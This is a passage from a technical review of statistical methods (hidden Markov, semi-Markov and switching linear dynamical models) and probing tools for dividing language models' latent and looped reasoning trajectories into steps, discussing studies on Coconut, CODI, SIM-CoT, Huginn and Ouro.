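The probability of staying in a regime determines how easily the model switches. With two regimes and a self-transition probability of 0.95, a path that leaves a regime for one sample and comes back contains two switches where the alternative contains two stays. The difference in log-probability is

2 × log(0.95 / 0.05) = 5.9 nats

where a nat is one unit of natural logarithm. The data in that one sample must favour the other regime by more than 5.9 nats, or about 361 to 1, before the Viterbi path includes the excursion.

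With means of 0 and 2, a value y favours the second regime by 2(y − 1) nats. A single value would have to exceed 3.9. An ordinary value of 2 contributes only 2 nats, so the excursion would need three such values in a row. A switch without a return costs half as much, 2.9 nats. The cost of a return trip depends strongly on the self-transition probability:

| Self-transition probability | Cost of a one-sample excursion | Average stay |
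| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 nats | 2 samples |
| 0.8 | 2.8 nats | 5 samples |
| 0.95 | 5.9 nats | 20 samples |
| 0.99 | 9.2 nats | 100 samples |

If a state's self-transition probability is a, a stay in that state lasts exactly d samples with probability a^(d−1) × (1 − a). The mean stay is 1/(1 − a) samples, but the most likely duration is one sample, however large a is.

A hidden semi-Markov model removes this restriction by giving each regime its own distribution of durations, D_i(d). When the model enters regime i, it draws a duration, stays that long, and then has to move to a different regime. A segment of length d contributes

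D_i(d) × e_i(y_{t+1}) × … × e_i(y_{t+d})

Jercog, Roxin and colleagues (2017), in *UP-DOWN cortical dynamics reflect state transitions in a bistable network*, used a hidden semi-Markov model on recordings from seven anesthetized rats, whose cortex alternates between firing and near silence. The firing periods averaged 0.43 seconds and the near-silent periods 0.46 seconds, with a standard deviation about 0.7 times the mean. In an ordinary HMM, that ratio is close to 1 when stays last many samples, so the durations would vary too much to match these data. A semi-Markov model could also rule out segments that last only one loop in a looped network, although the researcher would need a reason to think real steps last longer.

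### Regimes with their own rules of motion

An HMM with fixed means splits a converging series such as 14, 10, 8, 7, … into several regimes, much as the squared-error cost splits it into several segments. A switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) gives each regime a linear rule instead:

- P(z_{t+1} = j | z_t = i) = T_ij
- x_{t+1} = A_z x_t + b_z + noise, where z is the regime at t + 1

Here x is the continuous state, and one regime with A = 0.5 and b = 3 covers the whole series. In neuroscience, x is usually unobserved too, and another equation links it to the recorded neurons. A researcher who records a network's vectors already has x, so the model is an autoregressive HMM, and the forward and backward passes above can fit it with little change.

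The ordinary SLDS treats switches as random events that do not depend on x. In a looped model, a change in the rule of motion depends on where the state is, so the recurrent SLDS fits better. As Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics*, the probability of the next regime depends on both the current regime and the continuous state:

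P(z_{t+1} = j | z_t = i, x_t) = π_j(i, x_t)

Suppose a network's hidden state is a single number, s. At each step, the network halves s and adds 3 if s is at least 7, and otherwise only halves it. Starting from 22, s becomes 14, 10, 8, 7, 6.5, 3.25 and 1.63. A recurrent switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) could learn the two rules and the threshold between them.

Fitting a recurrent SLDS could also produce a threshold that does not exist in the network. Kong and colleagues describe the model as approximating a nonlinear landscape with linear pieces. For example, an update that squares any number between 0 and 1 is a single smooth rule, but two straight lines fit it better than one, and with evenly spread data the best place to divide them is 0.5. A neural network's update is nonlinear, so a better fit with several regimes is not enough to show that its computation has several steps.

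### How many regimes

The fit alone cannot determine the number of regimes, because any regime can be split into identical copies without changing the fit. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, prove that some models with too many regimes fit exactly as well as the true one but switch more often. Suppose two regimes each occupy half the time and have a self-transition probability of 0.95. If one is replaced with two identical copies, and a copy is chosen at random whenever the model would have stayed in the original regime, the predictions do not change, but the overall probability of staying in the same regime falls from 95% to 71%. This is called over-segmentation, because the extra boundaries separate stretches that are the same.

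Testing the model on new data does not reliably prevent it. Li and La Camera (2025), in *A sticky Poisson Hidden Markov Model for solving the problem of over-segmentation*, found that the likelihood of held-out recordings kept rising or levelled off as they added regimes, with no clear peak. They compared this with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) from the previous section and the related Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower is better:

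- BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + K ln D
- AIC = −2 × log-likelihood + 2K

With K = 250 parameters and D = 15,000 time bins, the BIC penalty is about 2,400, while the AIC penalty is only 500.

Li and La Camera tested the criteria on simulated recordings with a known number of regimes. With 20 neurons, BIC generally gave the right number. With 10 neurons, it gave too few when there were 20 or more regimes. AIC and the highest held-out likelihood tended to give too many. The derivation of BIC does not strictly apply to HMMs, so the main reason to trust it is these simulations, which support its use only on similar data.

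They also proposed a "sticky" HMM, which forces every self-transition probability above a threshold. To get an average duration of at least ⟨T⟩ with time bins of length dt, the threshold is 1 − dt/⟨T⟩. They used 0.8, which corresponds to five bins, or 250 milliseconds with their 50-millisecond bins. On one recording from the taste cortex of rats, the three versions of the model gave these results:

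| Model | Regimes chosen by BIC | Very rapid switching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Poisson HMM | 8 | Yes |
| HMM with a prior favouring persistence | 7 | Yes |
| Sticky HMM | 3 | No |

The drop from eight regimes to three depends heavily on the threshold, since the sticky model never converged on this recording with more than three. For the cortex, *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* (Brinkman, Yan and colleagues, 2022) provides independent evidence for such a threshold, giving typical state durations of 300 milliseconds to 3 seconds. Nobody has comparable evidence about how many loops a reasoning step lasts. A threshold of 0.8 would also require regimes to last at least five positions on average, nearly the whole latent phase of a six-position CODI model.

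Two of Li and La Camera's checks carry over more easily. First, they compared fits from 100 and 1,000 random starts. The chosen number of regimes differed in at most 20% of cases, and then only by one. Second, they shuffled the simulated recordings in two ways. When they put the time bins in random order, the sticky model failed to converge on any of the 72 datasets. When they shifted each neuron's recording by a different amount, which destroys the shared transitions, the model still returned regimes, but their number matched the true number poorly. Finding regimes is therefore weak evidence unless the same method fails, or does much worse, on suitable control data.

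### Four regimes in written reasoning

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fitted an SLDS to ordinary language models writing out their reasoning. They divided the text into sentences and recorded the final-layer hidden state after each one. Eight models produced about 9,800 trajectories with roughly 40,000 moves from one sentence to the next. The researchers discarded the smallest moves and found 40 principal components that captured about half of the variance. The SLDS was

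h_{t+1} = h_t + V(M_z Vᵀh_t + b_z) + noise

where V projects between the full state and the 40 components, and each regime z has its own M and b. BIC and AIC pointed to four regimes. The researchers compared versions of the model by R², the share of the variance in the next state that the model predicts:

| Model | R² on held-out data |
| --- | --- |
| One linear rule, full state | 0.51 |
| One regime, 40 components | 0.58 |
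| Four regimes, no projection | 0.60 |
| Four regimes, each with only a constant move | 0.35 |
| Four regimes, 40 components | 0.74 |

Elsewhere the paper gives 0.68 for the last model. The fitted rules carried over fairly well to other tasks but less well to other models. An SLDS fitted to Llama-2-70B on grade-school mathematics had an R² of 0.73 on that task, 0.65 on the same model's answers to general-knowledge questions, and 0.48 on another model's mathematics.

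In a second experiment, Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misleading prompts into about 3,000 reasoning texts of roughly 50 sentences each. They repeatedly asked the model whether it believed a false claim and fitted three regimes, which they interpreted as factual, uncertain and misinformed. The SLDS predicted with 88% accuracy whether Llama-2-70B would eventually accept the claim, compared with 68% for a small recurrent neural network. This result is more useful for safety monitoring than the first experiment's, because it links the regimes to whether the model accepts a false claim.

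The evidence that these models have four distinct phases of reasoning is weaker. The researchers' names for the phases, such as systematic decomposition and answer synthesis, are interpretations. Discarding small moves before fitting makes the remaining trajectory look more like a series of jumps. The researchers write that each prediction uses only past states, but they obtained the regime probabilities with the forward–backward method, which normally uses later states as well. If it did so here, the predictions were based partly on the states being predicted, and the R² values for several regimes are too high.

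### Persistent regimes after reasoning training

Harrasse and colleagues studied how training a model to reason affects such regimes. They compared base models with versions trained for reasoning, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. They also used punctuation to split the text into sentences, and took the state at each sentence's last token. Instead of PCA, they used CEBRA, a method from neuroscience that trains an encoder to place neighbouring moments close together. They then fitted a switching model with EM and chose the number of regimes by BIC.

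The most consistent difference was that, in every model family, the reasoning version's transition probabilities were further from uniform, which made its next regime more predictable. The change in persistence was less consistent, despite the paper's title. Averaged across benchmarks, the probability of staying in the same regime rose from 0.70 to 0.82 in Llama-8B but fell from 0.78 to 0.77 in Qwen-14B.

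The results were clearer on grade-school problems that both versions solved, with the number of regimes fixed at five. The average segment lengthened from 2.9 to 8.7 sentences in Qwen-14B and from 2.2 to 4.7 in Qwen-1.5B. Better accuracy therefore cannot explain the whole difference.

Several controls bear on whether the method created the regimes itself:

- **Sentence order.** When the researchers shuffled the sentences and fitted the model again, the average segment in Qwen-14B's reasoning version fell from 8.0 to 3.0 sentences on the same benchmark. The switching model also went from predicting slightly better than a single linear rule to predicting much worse.
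- **The encoder.** CEBRA normally pulls neighbouring sentences together, which could create persistence. Training it on non-neighbouring pairs lowered the base version of Qwen-14B from 0.74 to 0.50 on this benchmark, so the encoder does add persistence. But the reasoning version still had the higher value in all 12 comparisons.
- **The prior.** Removing a prior on the transitions changed almost nothing. This says little about persistence, because the prior as written adds the same amount to every transition, including switches.
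- **Swapped labels.** Applying the fitted rules to the wrong regimes made predictions worse. This would happen with almost any successful fit, since EM chose the labels to make those rules work.

Shuffling the sentences is the strongest of these controls. It shows that their order matters, but a smoothly changing trajectory would also lose its structure when shuffled.

The regimes partly matched recognisable activities. Harrasse and colleagues had a language model label each sentence, and in Qwen-1.5B a single regime contained 78% of the sentences about uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. They also used the regimes to choose among partial solutions. This method beat a standard majority vote over several answers in 11 of 12 settings, and its average gain across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points.

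Another experiment nudged base models toward the transitions of their reasoning versions, using problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the nudge, at least one of eight new attempts succeeded on 22% to 60% of problems, depending on the setting. The baseline of zero is misleading because the problems were selected for those eight failures. Eight new attempts without the nudge might also have solved some of them.

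Both studies first cut the text into sentences, so they can place boundaries only between sentences, not within unwritten computation. Their regimes group written steps into longer phases rather than dividing a stretch without text into steps. Harrasse and colleagues state that they make no claim about reasoning without observable intermediate steps.

### Adapting the method to latent trajectories

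The sentence-level studies still provide most of the tools for latent trajectories. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Record the same layer in every loop, or the state at every latent position. Set aside whole problems for testing, because neighbouring states from one problem are too similar to serve as independent test data.
2. Fit a projection on the training problems only, and repeat the analysis with different numbers of components.
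3. Fit three models without regimes: one linear rule, one smooth nonlinear rule, and a separate linear rule for each loop or latent position.
4. Fit switching models with one to about six regimes, using around 100 random starts for each. Compare them by BIC and by how well they predict the test problems.
5. Repeat the fit on simulated trajectories from the models without regimes. If the switching model finds as many regimes there, the regimes in the real data are not evidence of steps.
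6. Decode the regimes, leave uncertain points unassigned, and keep only boundaries that survive changes to the starts, the projection and the assumed noise.

If every problem changes regime at the same loop, the regimes may reflect the AI model's architecture rather than the individual problem. The third step therefore fits a separate rule to each loop for comparison. A switching model's boundaries can count as specific to a problem only if it outperforms this rule-per-loop model on new problems.

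CODI makes only five moves on a single problem, too few to fit even a model with two regimes in ten dimensions, which has 332 parameters by Harrasse and colleagues' formula. Pooling the 8,792 word problems that Duraipandian and colleagues used would give almost 44,000 moves, which is plenty for estimating shared rules, but the location of each boundary would still depend on very few points.

In Huginn's full 5,280 dimensions, each regime would need about 42 million parameters, most of them in the matrix A. The states therefore have to be projected into fewer dimensions, but this can discard the information that separates two steps. CEBRA is a risky way to project them because it can add the persistence that the researcher wants to measure. PCA is a safer starting point, though it also has known distortions.

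An HMM for neurons treats small irregularities as noise in the firing. A network's updates are deterministic, so its trajectory has almost no such noise, and an SLDS that finds a nearly perfect rule will estimate a variance close to zero. Its likelihood then grows without limit, which software prevents by setting a minimum variance. If that minimum is too small, slight differences in prediction can outweigh the persistence of the regimes. Suppose two regimes predict values 0.1 apart, and the true value matches one of them. The match is worth only 0.5 nats with a variance of 0.01, but 50 nats with a variance of 0.0001, far more than the 5.9 needed for a brief switch to another regime and back.

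A deterministic network can still have discrete regimes. Brinkman and colleagues describe deterministic networks that stay in one pattern of activity for a while, then switch to another at times that look random. But researchers using the usual statistics need a source of variation to judge which differences are meaningful. Huginn has one because it starts from random noise, so a researcher can run the same question from many starts and treat the runs as repeated trials. These would be most informative in the early loops, before the runs approach the same fixed point.

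If easy and hard questions occupy different regions of the state space, a model fitted to both may assign one regime to each kind of question. The regimes would look extremely persistent because no trajectory leaves them, but they would separate kinds of question, not steps of reasoning. Checking how many trajectories visit more than one regime helps detect this problem, and grouping questions by difficulty and fitting each group separately helps avoid it.

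Pooling also affects what kind of step the model can find. In the pen problem, the state after the first calculation holds a 12, while the state at the same point in another problem might hold a 20. A regime shared by both can represent "has finished multiplying" but not either number. To find changes in content, a researcher could fit a forward-only model like Baldassano and colleagues' to repeated runs of a single question, so that each question has its own patterns. Shared regimes are better for finding operations that recur across questions, such as multiplication or checking.

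## Matching continuous thoughts to written steps

A continuous-thought model would be easy to segment if each latent position corresponded to one written step. Of the three main training methods, only SIM-CoT requires this correspondence. Researchers have still found intermediate results at particular positions in models trained without this requirement, but the positions match written steps only loosely, and the match gets worse as problems get longer.

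### What Coconut and CODI learn to match

Coconut's training begins with ordinary written solutions. At stage k, as Hao and colleagues describe it, k × c latent positions replace the first k written steps. They set c to 2 for grade-school mathematics and 1 for logic puzzles. With c = 2, the training text for the pen problem would change like this:

```
stage 0: question → "3 × 4 = 12" → "12 − 5 = 7" → "7"
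stage 1: question → [h1] [h2] → "12 − 5 = 7" → "7"
stage 2: question → [h1] [h2] [h3] [h4] → "7"
```

At stage 1, training scores the model only on the text after h2. The model needs the 12 to write "12 − 5 = 7", but it could compute the 12 at either latent position or from the question while writing.

On mathematics problems, the schedule stops adding positions after three steps, and a final stage deletes any remaining text. Every problem therefore gets six latent positions, whether its written solution has two steps or five. The written steps are still useful as a guide. Coconut solved 34.1% of GSM8K problems with the staged schedule and 14.4% without it, while a model trained on answers alone solved 16.5%.

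CODI's training says even less about individual positions. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, align the written and latent states only at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". For a network with M layers, the alignment loss is

(1/M) Σ_l |h_l(written) − h_l(latent)|

Training reduces this difference by adjusting only the latent side. Without the loss, the GPT-2 version's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 24.5%. But the loss depends only on the state at the colon, so it doesn't constrain how the six latent positions divide the work.

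CODI's training data also omits the last step of every written solution. Otherwise the model could copy the 7 from "12 − 5 = 7" to the colon, and the state there would reveal little about the reasoning. Keeping the last step lowered accuracy to 31.7%. A researcher matching a CODI trajectory to the pen problem should therefore look for the 12 and not expect a separate unit for the 7.

Intermediate results often appear among the decoded tokens. Shen and colleagues took problems that CODI had solved and checked whether the top five decoded tokens included the intermediate results from the written solution. The match rate was 97.1% for problems with one step, 83.9% for two and 75.0% for three. This test is lenient because, if a match at any position counts, five tokens at six positions give 30 chances to find a small number.

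The states may also contain more than the readable numbers. When Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out just the intermediate results, it reached 34.0%. Adding the operators raised this to 35.7%, well below CODI. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because CODI also learned from the full written solutions.

### SIM-CoT builds the boundaries in

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, add a second language model during training. This decoder receives one latent state z_k and has to write out step k, without seeing the question or the other latent states. If y_{k,t} is token t of step k, the added loss is

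−Σ_k Σ_t log p(y_{k,t} | z_k, earlier tokens of step k)

The training signal passes through the decoder into z_k, so training shapes the state to contain the information the decoder uses. The finished model runs without the decoder, but a researcher can keep the decoder to read the latent states. On a word problem about a watermelon harvest, the decoder turned four successive latent states into 0.3 × 120 = 36, 120 − 36 = 84, ¾ × 84 = 63 and 84 − 63 = 21.

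Accuracy improved in every combination of base model and method, as these GSM8K results show:

| Base model | Method | Without SIM-CoT | With SIM-CoT | Written reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Coconut | 33.2% | 42.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CODI | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CODI | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
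| Llama 3.1 8B | CODI | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

Coconut gains much more than CODI, perhaps because it started with less guidance. On the two largest models, written reasoning still performs much better.

SIM-CoT also prevents a failure that could mislead anyone segmenting a trajectory. When Wei and colleagues gave Coconut enough latent positions for five written steps, training sometimes collapsed and accuracy dropped to 12.5%. The average distance between latent states was 4.2 in a collapsed model, 28.3 in a healthy one, and 32.8 with SIM-CoT. The collapsed model's states decoded mostly to numbers, with the operators missing. A change-point algorithm would probably find one long segment in such a trajectory, however many steps the problem needed.

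Even here, the number of latent positions differs from the number of steps. In the Coconut version, each written step covers two positions, and any positions left over after the model reaches its answer repeat that answer. Wei and colleagues leave these repeats out of their illustrations. To count the steps, a researcher would need to merge each pair and drop the repeats.

A decoded equation also doesn't prove that every part of it was in the state, because the decoder is a full language model that can do arithmetic. If z₂ held only 120, 36 and a minus sign, the decoder could still subtract and write "120 − 36 = 84". To find out whether z₂ contains the 84, a researcher would have to look for it with a simpler readout, or replace z₂ with a state from a problem with a different result and see whether later steps change.

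### Two results in a three-step problem

Cywinski and colleagues' CODI model, built on Llama 3.2 1B, had no such decoder. In the team problem described earlier, the third latent vector encoded the result 8 and the fifth encoded 16. The same pattern held across 1,000 prompts, which the researchers made by filling 20 templates with numbers from 1 to 10. Both results had a high probability under the logit lens even when the model's final answer was wrong, so a monitor could read two correct steps and still miss the error.

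The researchers also tried to steer the answer by replacing the fifth vector with an average over problems with a different second result. If the replacement carries a 20 instead of a 16, the answer should change from 8 + 16 = 24 to 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the expected new answer much more often than after a random replacement, but still not very often. The prompt was unchanged and still supported the original answer.

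In another experiment, the researchers removed information about the prompt's numbers by averaging the model's activations on the prompt over 50 versions of the same template. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% on the intact prompt. Vectors averaged over other problems with the same intermediate results worked equally well, while vectors from problems with different results did not help. This is good evidence that the useful content of these vectors is the intermediate results, and that the model also gets much of its answer directly from the prompt.

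Latent reasoning improved this model's overall accuracy only modestly. The model solved 36.7% of GSM8K problems when it answered immediately, 41.6% with latent reasoning and 42.1% with written reasoning. Even a perfect division of the latent trajectory into steps would therefore leave much of the model's computation unexplained.

All 20 templates needed exactly two intermediate results. The experiment shows where those results go, but not whether the boundaries would move if a problem needed one result or four.

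### Alternating between storing and computing

The gap between the third and fifth vectors fits an earlier observation by CODI's developers. Shen and colleagues found seemingly meaningless positions between those that decoded to intermediate results, and suggested that a calculation might need more than one pass. *Scratchpad Thinking* (Goyal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a regular cycle in which even-numbered positions store numbers and odd-numbered positions operate on them. Interfering with numerical features did the most damage at even positions, and when the model was forced to answer early, accuracy jumped after odd ones. If this is right, a written calculation corresponds most naturally to a pair of latent positions.

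neverix, in *neverix's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar pattern in the GPT-2 version of CODI. Results were the top decoded token at odd positions, while even positions decoded to apparently random characters. Odd positions attended to the numbers that went into each calculation. When a later calculation needed an earlier result, however, it attended to the even position after the one where the result was readable. neverix concludes that the even positions store results for later use.

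A separate series of forum posts examined the Llama-based model that Cywinski and colleagues had released. In *Latent Reasoning Sprint 2*, a tuned lens found the final answer most often at positions 2 and 4, while a linear probe trained to tell final answers from intermediate results responded most strongly at positions 3 and 5. The post cites both sets of peaks as support for the storage cycle, which makes that account hard to test, since a peak at either an odd or an even position would fit it. A tuned lens can also complete a calculation that the model has not finished. An earlier post in the series gives 10 as the answer to the team problem, but the correct answer is 24. *Latent Reasoning Sprint 4* reports that odd and even positions separate clearly along the first two principal components, which supports a difference between them but doesn't identify what each kind does.

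Some of the disagreement may come from numbering. A fed-back vector is the output of one position and the input of the next, so two studies can assign the same vector to different positions. Cywinski and colleagues' model makes six latent passes but has seven latent vectors, because the opening marker also produces one. Their numbering apparently includes that vector, since replacing the last two vectors with random ones did no harm, whereas changing the result in the fifth did. If so, the third vector is the output of the second latent position. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the position labelled z₂ likewise decodes to an intermediate result. The "storage" positions in one study could therefore be the positions where another study reads a newly computed result.

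The spacing is more reliable than the labels. On short arithmetic problems, a new result tends to appear about every two positions. Training on latent reasoning may not cause this pattern, because *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports similar alternation in control models that did not have this training.

### Longer chains leave fewer readable results

In the two-step task that Liang and Pan used, described earlier, s₁ is the first input, and the model computes

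- s₂ = s₁x₂ + 1 (mod 50)
- s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. The inputs 3, 4 and 5 give a middle value of 13 and an answer of 16.

The 13 is readable at every latent position, but patching worked only near the start. A swap between two problems tests this more directly. The inputs 7, 2 and 5 end with the same number but have a middle value of 15 and an answer of 26. If a state carries the middle value, copying it from this problem into the first should change the answer from 16 to 26. Liang and Pan performed such swaps on many pairs. The last column gives the exact figures for the attention test described earlier:

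| Place in the trajectory | Swap produces the other problem's answer | Accuracy if the answer can attend only to this place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Position 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Position 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Position 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Position 6 | 0% | 28% |

Both columns fit the earlier explanation that the 13 exists in several copies. The model probably computes it at the opening marker and copies it to later positions, since the marker strongly influences the answer but the model hardly reads from the marker directly when it answers. So one written step can take up most of a latent trajectory, with nothing to separate one position from the next.

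With three steps, the model usually forms both intermediate results. The earlier one is readable from the opening marker onward, and the later one is most readable at the closing marker. In some training runs, only the later result appears.

In problems with four or more steps, usually only the last one or two results before the answer remain readable. In a five-step problem, for example, s₄ can appear early in the latent trajectory and s₅ near its end, with no clear trace of s₂ or s₃. The same thing happened in a problem with 31 steps. Changing the number of latent positions from 1 to as many as 20 did not reliably produce a longer sequence of results, so researchers cannot expect to recover the missing steps by adding positions.

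Liang and Pan also tested which part of CODI's training produces the pattern. It remained when they removed the alignment loss, but disappeared when they also stopped training the network to write out solutions. The resemblance to written steps seems to come mainly from training the same weights to write those steps. A model that learned latent reasoning without written examples might not show it.

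### Why early results can disappear

Liang and Pan's explanation is that some tasks don't require a model to keep exact intermediate values. For example, if the current value is 13 and the next input is 10, the model computes 13 × 10 + 1 = 131 and takes the remainder after division by 50, which is 31. Any other number that leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 5, such as 3, 8, 18 or 23, also leads to 31, so only that remainder matters for this step. Since the model receives all the inputs before latent reasoning begins, it could avoid computing the exact 13.

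Multiplying by x modulo m merges states in groups of d, where d is the greatest common divisor of x and m. With m = 50, only 20 of the 49 possible inputs have d = 1 and merge no states. The chance that none of the last three steps merges any states is (20/49)³, or about 7%. The answer usually depends on the last few inputs and a rough summary of everything before them, so it is reasonable for the model to keep only the latest results.

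If m is prime, no step merges states, so the full history continues to matter. With m = 41, the late results that had been readable with m = 50 disappeared, and accuracy was very low. Liang and Pan tested all moduli from 41 to 50 on sequences of up to 32 inputs. Five of them show the range:

| Modulus | Written reasoning | CODI | No reasoning steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
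| 46 = 2 × 23 | 93.6% | 16.7% | 5.9% |
| 48 = 2⁴ × 3 | 100% | 91.1% | 45.6% |
| 49 = 7² | 100% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| 50 = 2 × 5² | 100% | 44.0% | 25.8% |

CODI also does badly with the composite moduli 46 and 49, and their factors suggest why. With 46, an even input erases whether the state was odd or even, but only the input 23 can erase the rest, so the task is nearly as hard as one with the prime modulus 23. With 49, only multiples of 7 erase anything. With 48, by contrast, repeated even inputs keep erasing information until only the remainder after division by 3 is left. These results fit the general argument about forgetting better than they fit a split between prime and composite numbers.

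The missing pattern under prime moduli is weak evidence of how a successful computation would be divided into steps, because a model that gets fewer than 9% of answers right has mostly failed to learn the task.

To check that the effect did not depend on modular arithmetic, Liang and Pan built a task from eight fixed lookup tables, each of which maps every one of 50 states to a next state. They varied how many tables were one-to-one and how many merged states, meaning they sent different states to the same next state. On problems of two to four steps, CODI formed the intermediate results whether or not the tables were one-to-one. At five steps, all the intermediate results were still readable when every table merged states, mainly the late ones were readable when the tables were mixed, and none were readable when every table was one-to-one. The number of steps at which continuous thoughts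 stop matching written steps therefore depends on the task, as well as on the model and its training, and these experiments used very small networks.

For segmentation, probes should target the information that later steps need, which may be less than the written value. In the example with the input 10, a probe for the exact number 13 could fail even though the model has kept the remainder of 3. A researcher who knows the task's structure can identify which distinctions still matter at each step and train a probe for those.

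### Several search paths at once

Hao and colleagues claim that one latent position can hold several candidate next steps. They base this on an experiment with ProsQA, where the model has to find a path through a network of made-up categories. They stopped latent reasoning early, made the model continue in words, and recorded the probability of each category it might name next.

In one puzzle, the search starts from Alex, who belongs to four categories. After one latent position, the model gave the highest probability, 33%, to "lempus". After two, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which is reachable through "grimpus" but not "lempus", so the model had not committed to the option it first ranked highest. Across the test set, the probabilities were spread over several options after the first position and more concentrated after the second. Hao and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which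 explores all the options one step away before moving on to those two steps away.

The probabilities show that the model has not settled on one option, but this doesn't mean it is exploring several paths. A model that writes its reasoning also spreads probability over possible next words. The accuracy results don't show that it explores several paths either. Coconut solved 97.0% of the puzzles, but a version trained on the same schedule with fixed "pause" tokens in place of the fed-back states solved 96.6%, and one with no latent positions solved 95.5%. The model therefore doesn't need the fed-back states to do well on this test. In arithmetic, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* found little sign of several results sharing a position.

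If Coconut does search this way, a latent position could still be at the same depth as a written step. Position 1 would cover everything one link from Alex, and position 2 everything two links away, while a written solution names one category at each depth. A single intermediate result would be a poor label for such a segment, because the segment holds a changing set of candidates. A researcher would have to record the probability of every candidate and distinguish moving one link further from dropping options at the same depth. The first change could mark a boundary, while the second could happen gradually within a segment. Comparing the trajectory only with the correct path would miss the discarded options and could make a broad search look like a sequence of single steps.

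## Matching loops to reasoning steps

If each loop of a recurrent-depth model performed one inference, the loops would divide its reasoning into steps. Small models trained on problems with known steps come closest to this. They usually work through the steps in order, but depending on their training, a step can take several loops or one loop can perform several steps. There is much weaker evidence that Huginn and Ouro, which were trained on ordinary text, work through steps in order.

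### An early test on Huginn

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues, looked for reasoning steps in Huginn's loops. The researchers gave the model problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, told it to answer immediately, and ran it for 16 loops. After each loop, they ranked the vocabulary with the logit lens and the coda lens. If Huginn worked step by step, the intermediate result 6 should have risen in the ranking some loops before the answer 7. Instead, both rose in the first few loops, with the answer generally ahead. In most problems the two swapped places around loop 6. The researchers suggested that the model might be revising its answer but did not test this.

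The decoded text depended on both the layer and the lens. After the fourth layer of a loop, the logit lens produced words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens produced digits from the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens produced many digits and the coda lens produced words such as "answer". A researcher who tried only one combination of layer and lens could have concluded that the state contained no numbers.

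This is weak evidence that Huginn has no steps. The model solved only 19% of the 2,000 problems, and the ranking analysis covers just 67 solved problems with single-digit results. The comparison token was "the", but an unrelated digit would have been better, since any digit is likely to rise in the ranking when the model is predicting a number. Without that comparison, the rise of the 6 doesn't even show that Huginn computed it.

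Later work showed that the logit lens can miss reasoning steps. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), Sesodia, Sock and colleagues trained small looped models to follow a path through a list of links. At each number of loops they examined, the logit lens tracked every step in only one training run, while linear probes found the steps of four-step problems in most runs. Lu and colleagues trained no probes and acknowledged that their tools could have missed subtler reasoning. Still, nobody has yet reported a clear sequence of one step per loop in Huginn. According to a code repository cited in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), the logit lens finds no intermediate values in a reasoning version of Ouro-1.4B either.

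### A reading window that moves with the lens

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, read Huginn and Ouro with a different tool. The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in an intermediate state h_v would change a later state h_t, averaged over many texts:

J_v = average of ∂h_t / ∂h_v

The lens multiplies the intermediate state by this matrix and decodes the result into tokens. Its target is the later state. Unlike the tuned lens, it is not trained to predict the right token, so it is less likely to complete a calculation itself.

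The averaging limits the distance over which the lens works. Suppose raising one number in the state by 1 raises a number in the target by 0.8 on one text and lowers it by 0.8 on another. The average effect is zero, although the state affects the target both times. Over longer distances, the effects vary more between texts and increasingly cancel out. In Huginn, each lens works only for the one or two loops before its target.

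As a result, the same information can appear to move. Wang and Reid ran Huginn once on "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is" and read the run through four lenses:

| Target of the lens | Loops at which "Tokyo" ranks first |
| --- | --- |
| Loop 4 | 2–3 |
| Loop 8 | 7 |
| Loop 12 | 10–11 |
| Final output | 14–15 |

Together, the four lenses suggest that the answer is present from loop 2 or 3 until the end, although someone using only the third lens would conclude that Huginn works it out at loop 10. Uneven spacing between targets can also create a false trend. Readable concepts seemed to accumulate from loop to loop with four targets, but with a target at every loop, the count on one test prompt stayed roughly level through most of the run. Researchers should therefore take every lens reading at the same distance from its target before segmenting the series.

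The early appearance of "Tokyo" suggests another reason Lu and colleagues saw no separation. If Huginn gets from sushi to Japan to Tokyo in two or three loops, one reading per loop may be too coarse to catch the intermediate step, Japan.

### Huginn recomputes and Ouro rebuilds

Wang and Reid found that the answer stays present in Huginn for many loops because the model keeps recomputing it from the question, which enters again at every loop, and not because the model remembers it. When they cut off this input from loop 8, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop, and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. Removing the input could have broken the model, so their second experiment is more convincing. They replaced the input partway through the run with that of a similar question. The model gave the new question's answer in all 30 tests, even when the swap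 came at loop 12 of 16, and the old answer faded within about two loops.

Dividing this trajectory by content would put loops 3 to 16 in one segment, because the readable answer stays the same. The model is still computing during those loops, since it needs the question throughout. This is consistent with the earlier finding that Huginn's states settle quickly, because a settled state can depend on a computation that repeats in every loop.

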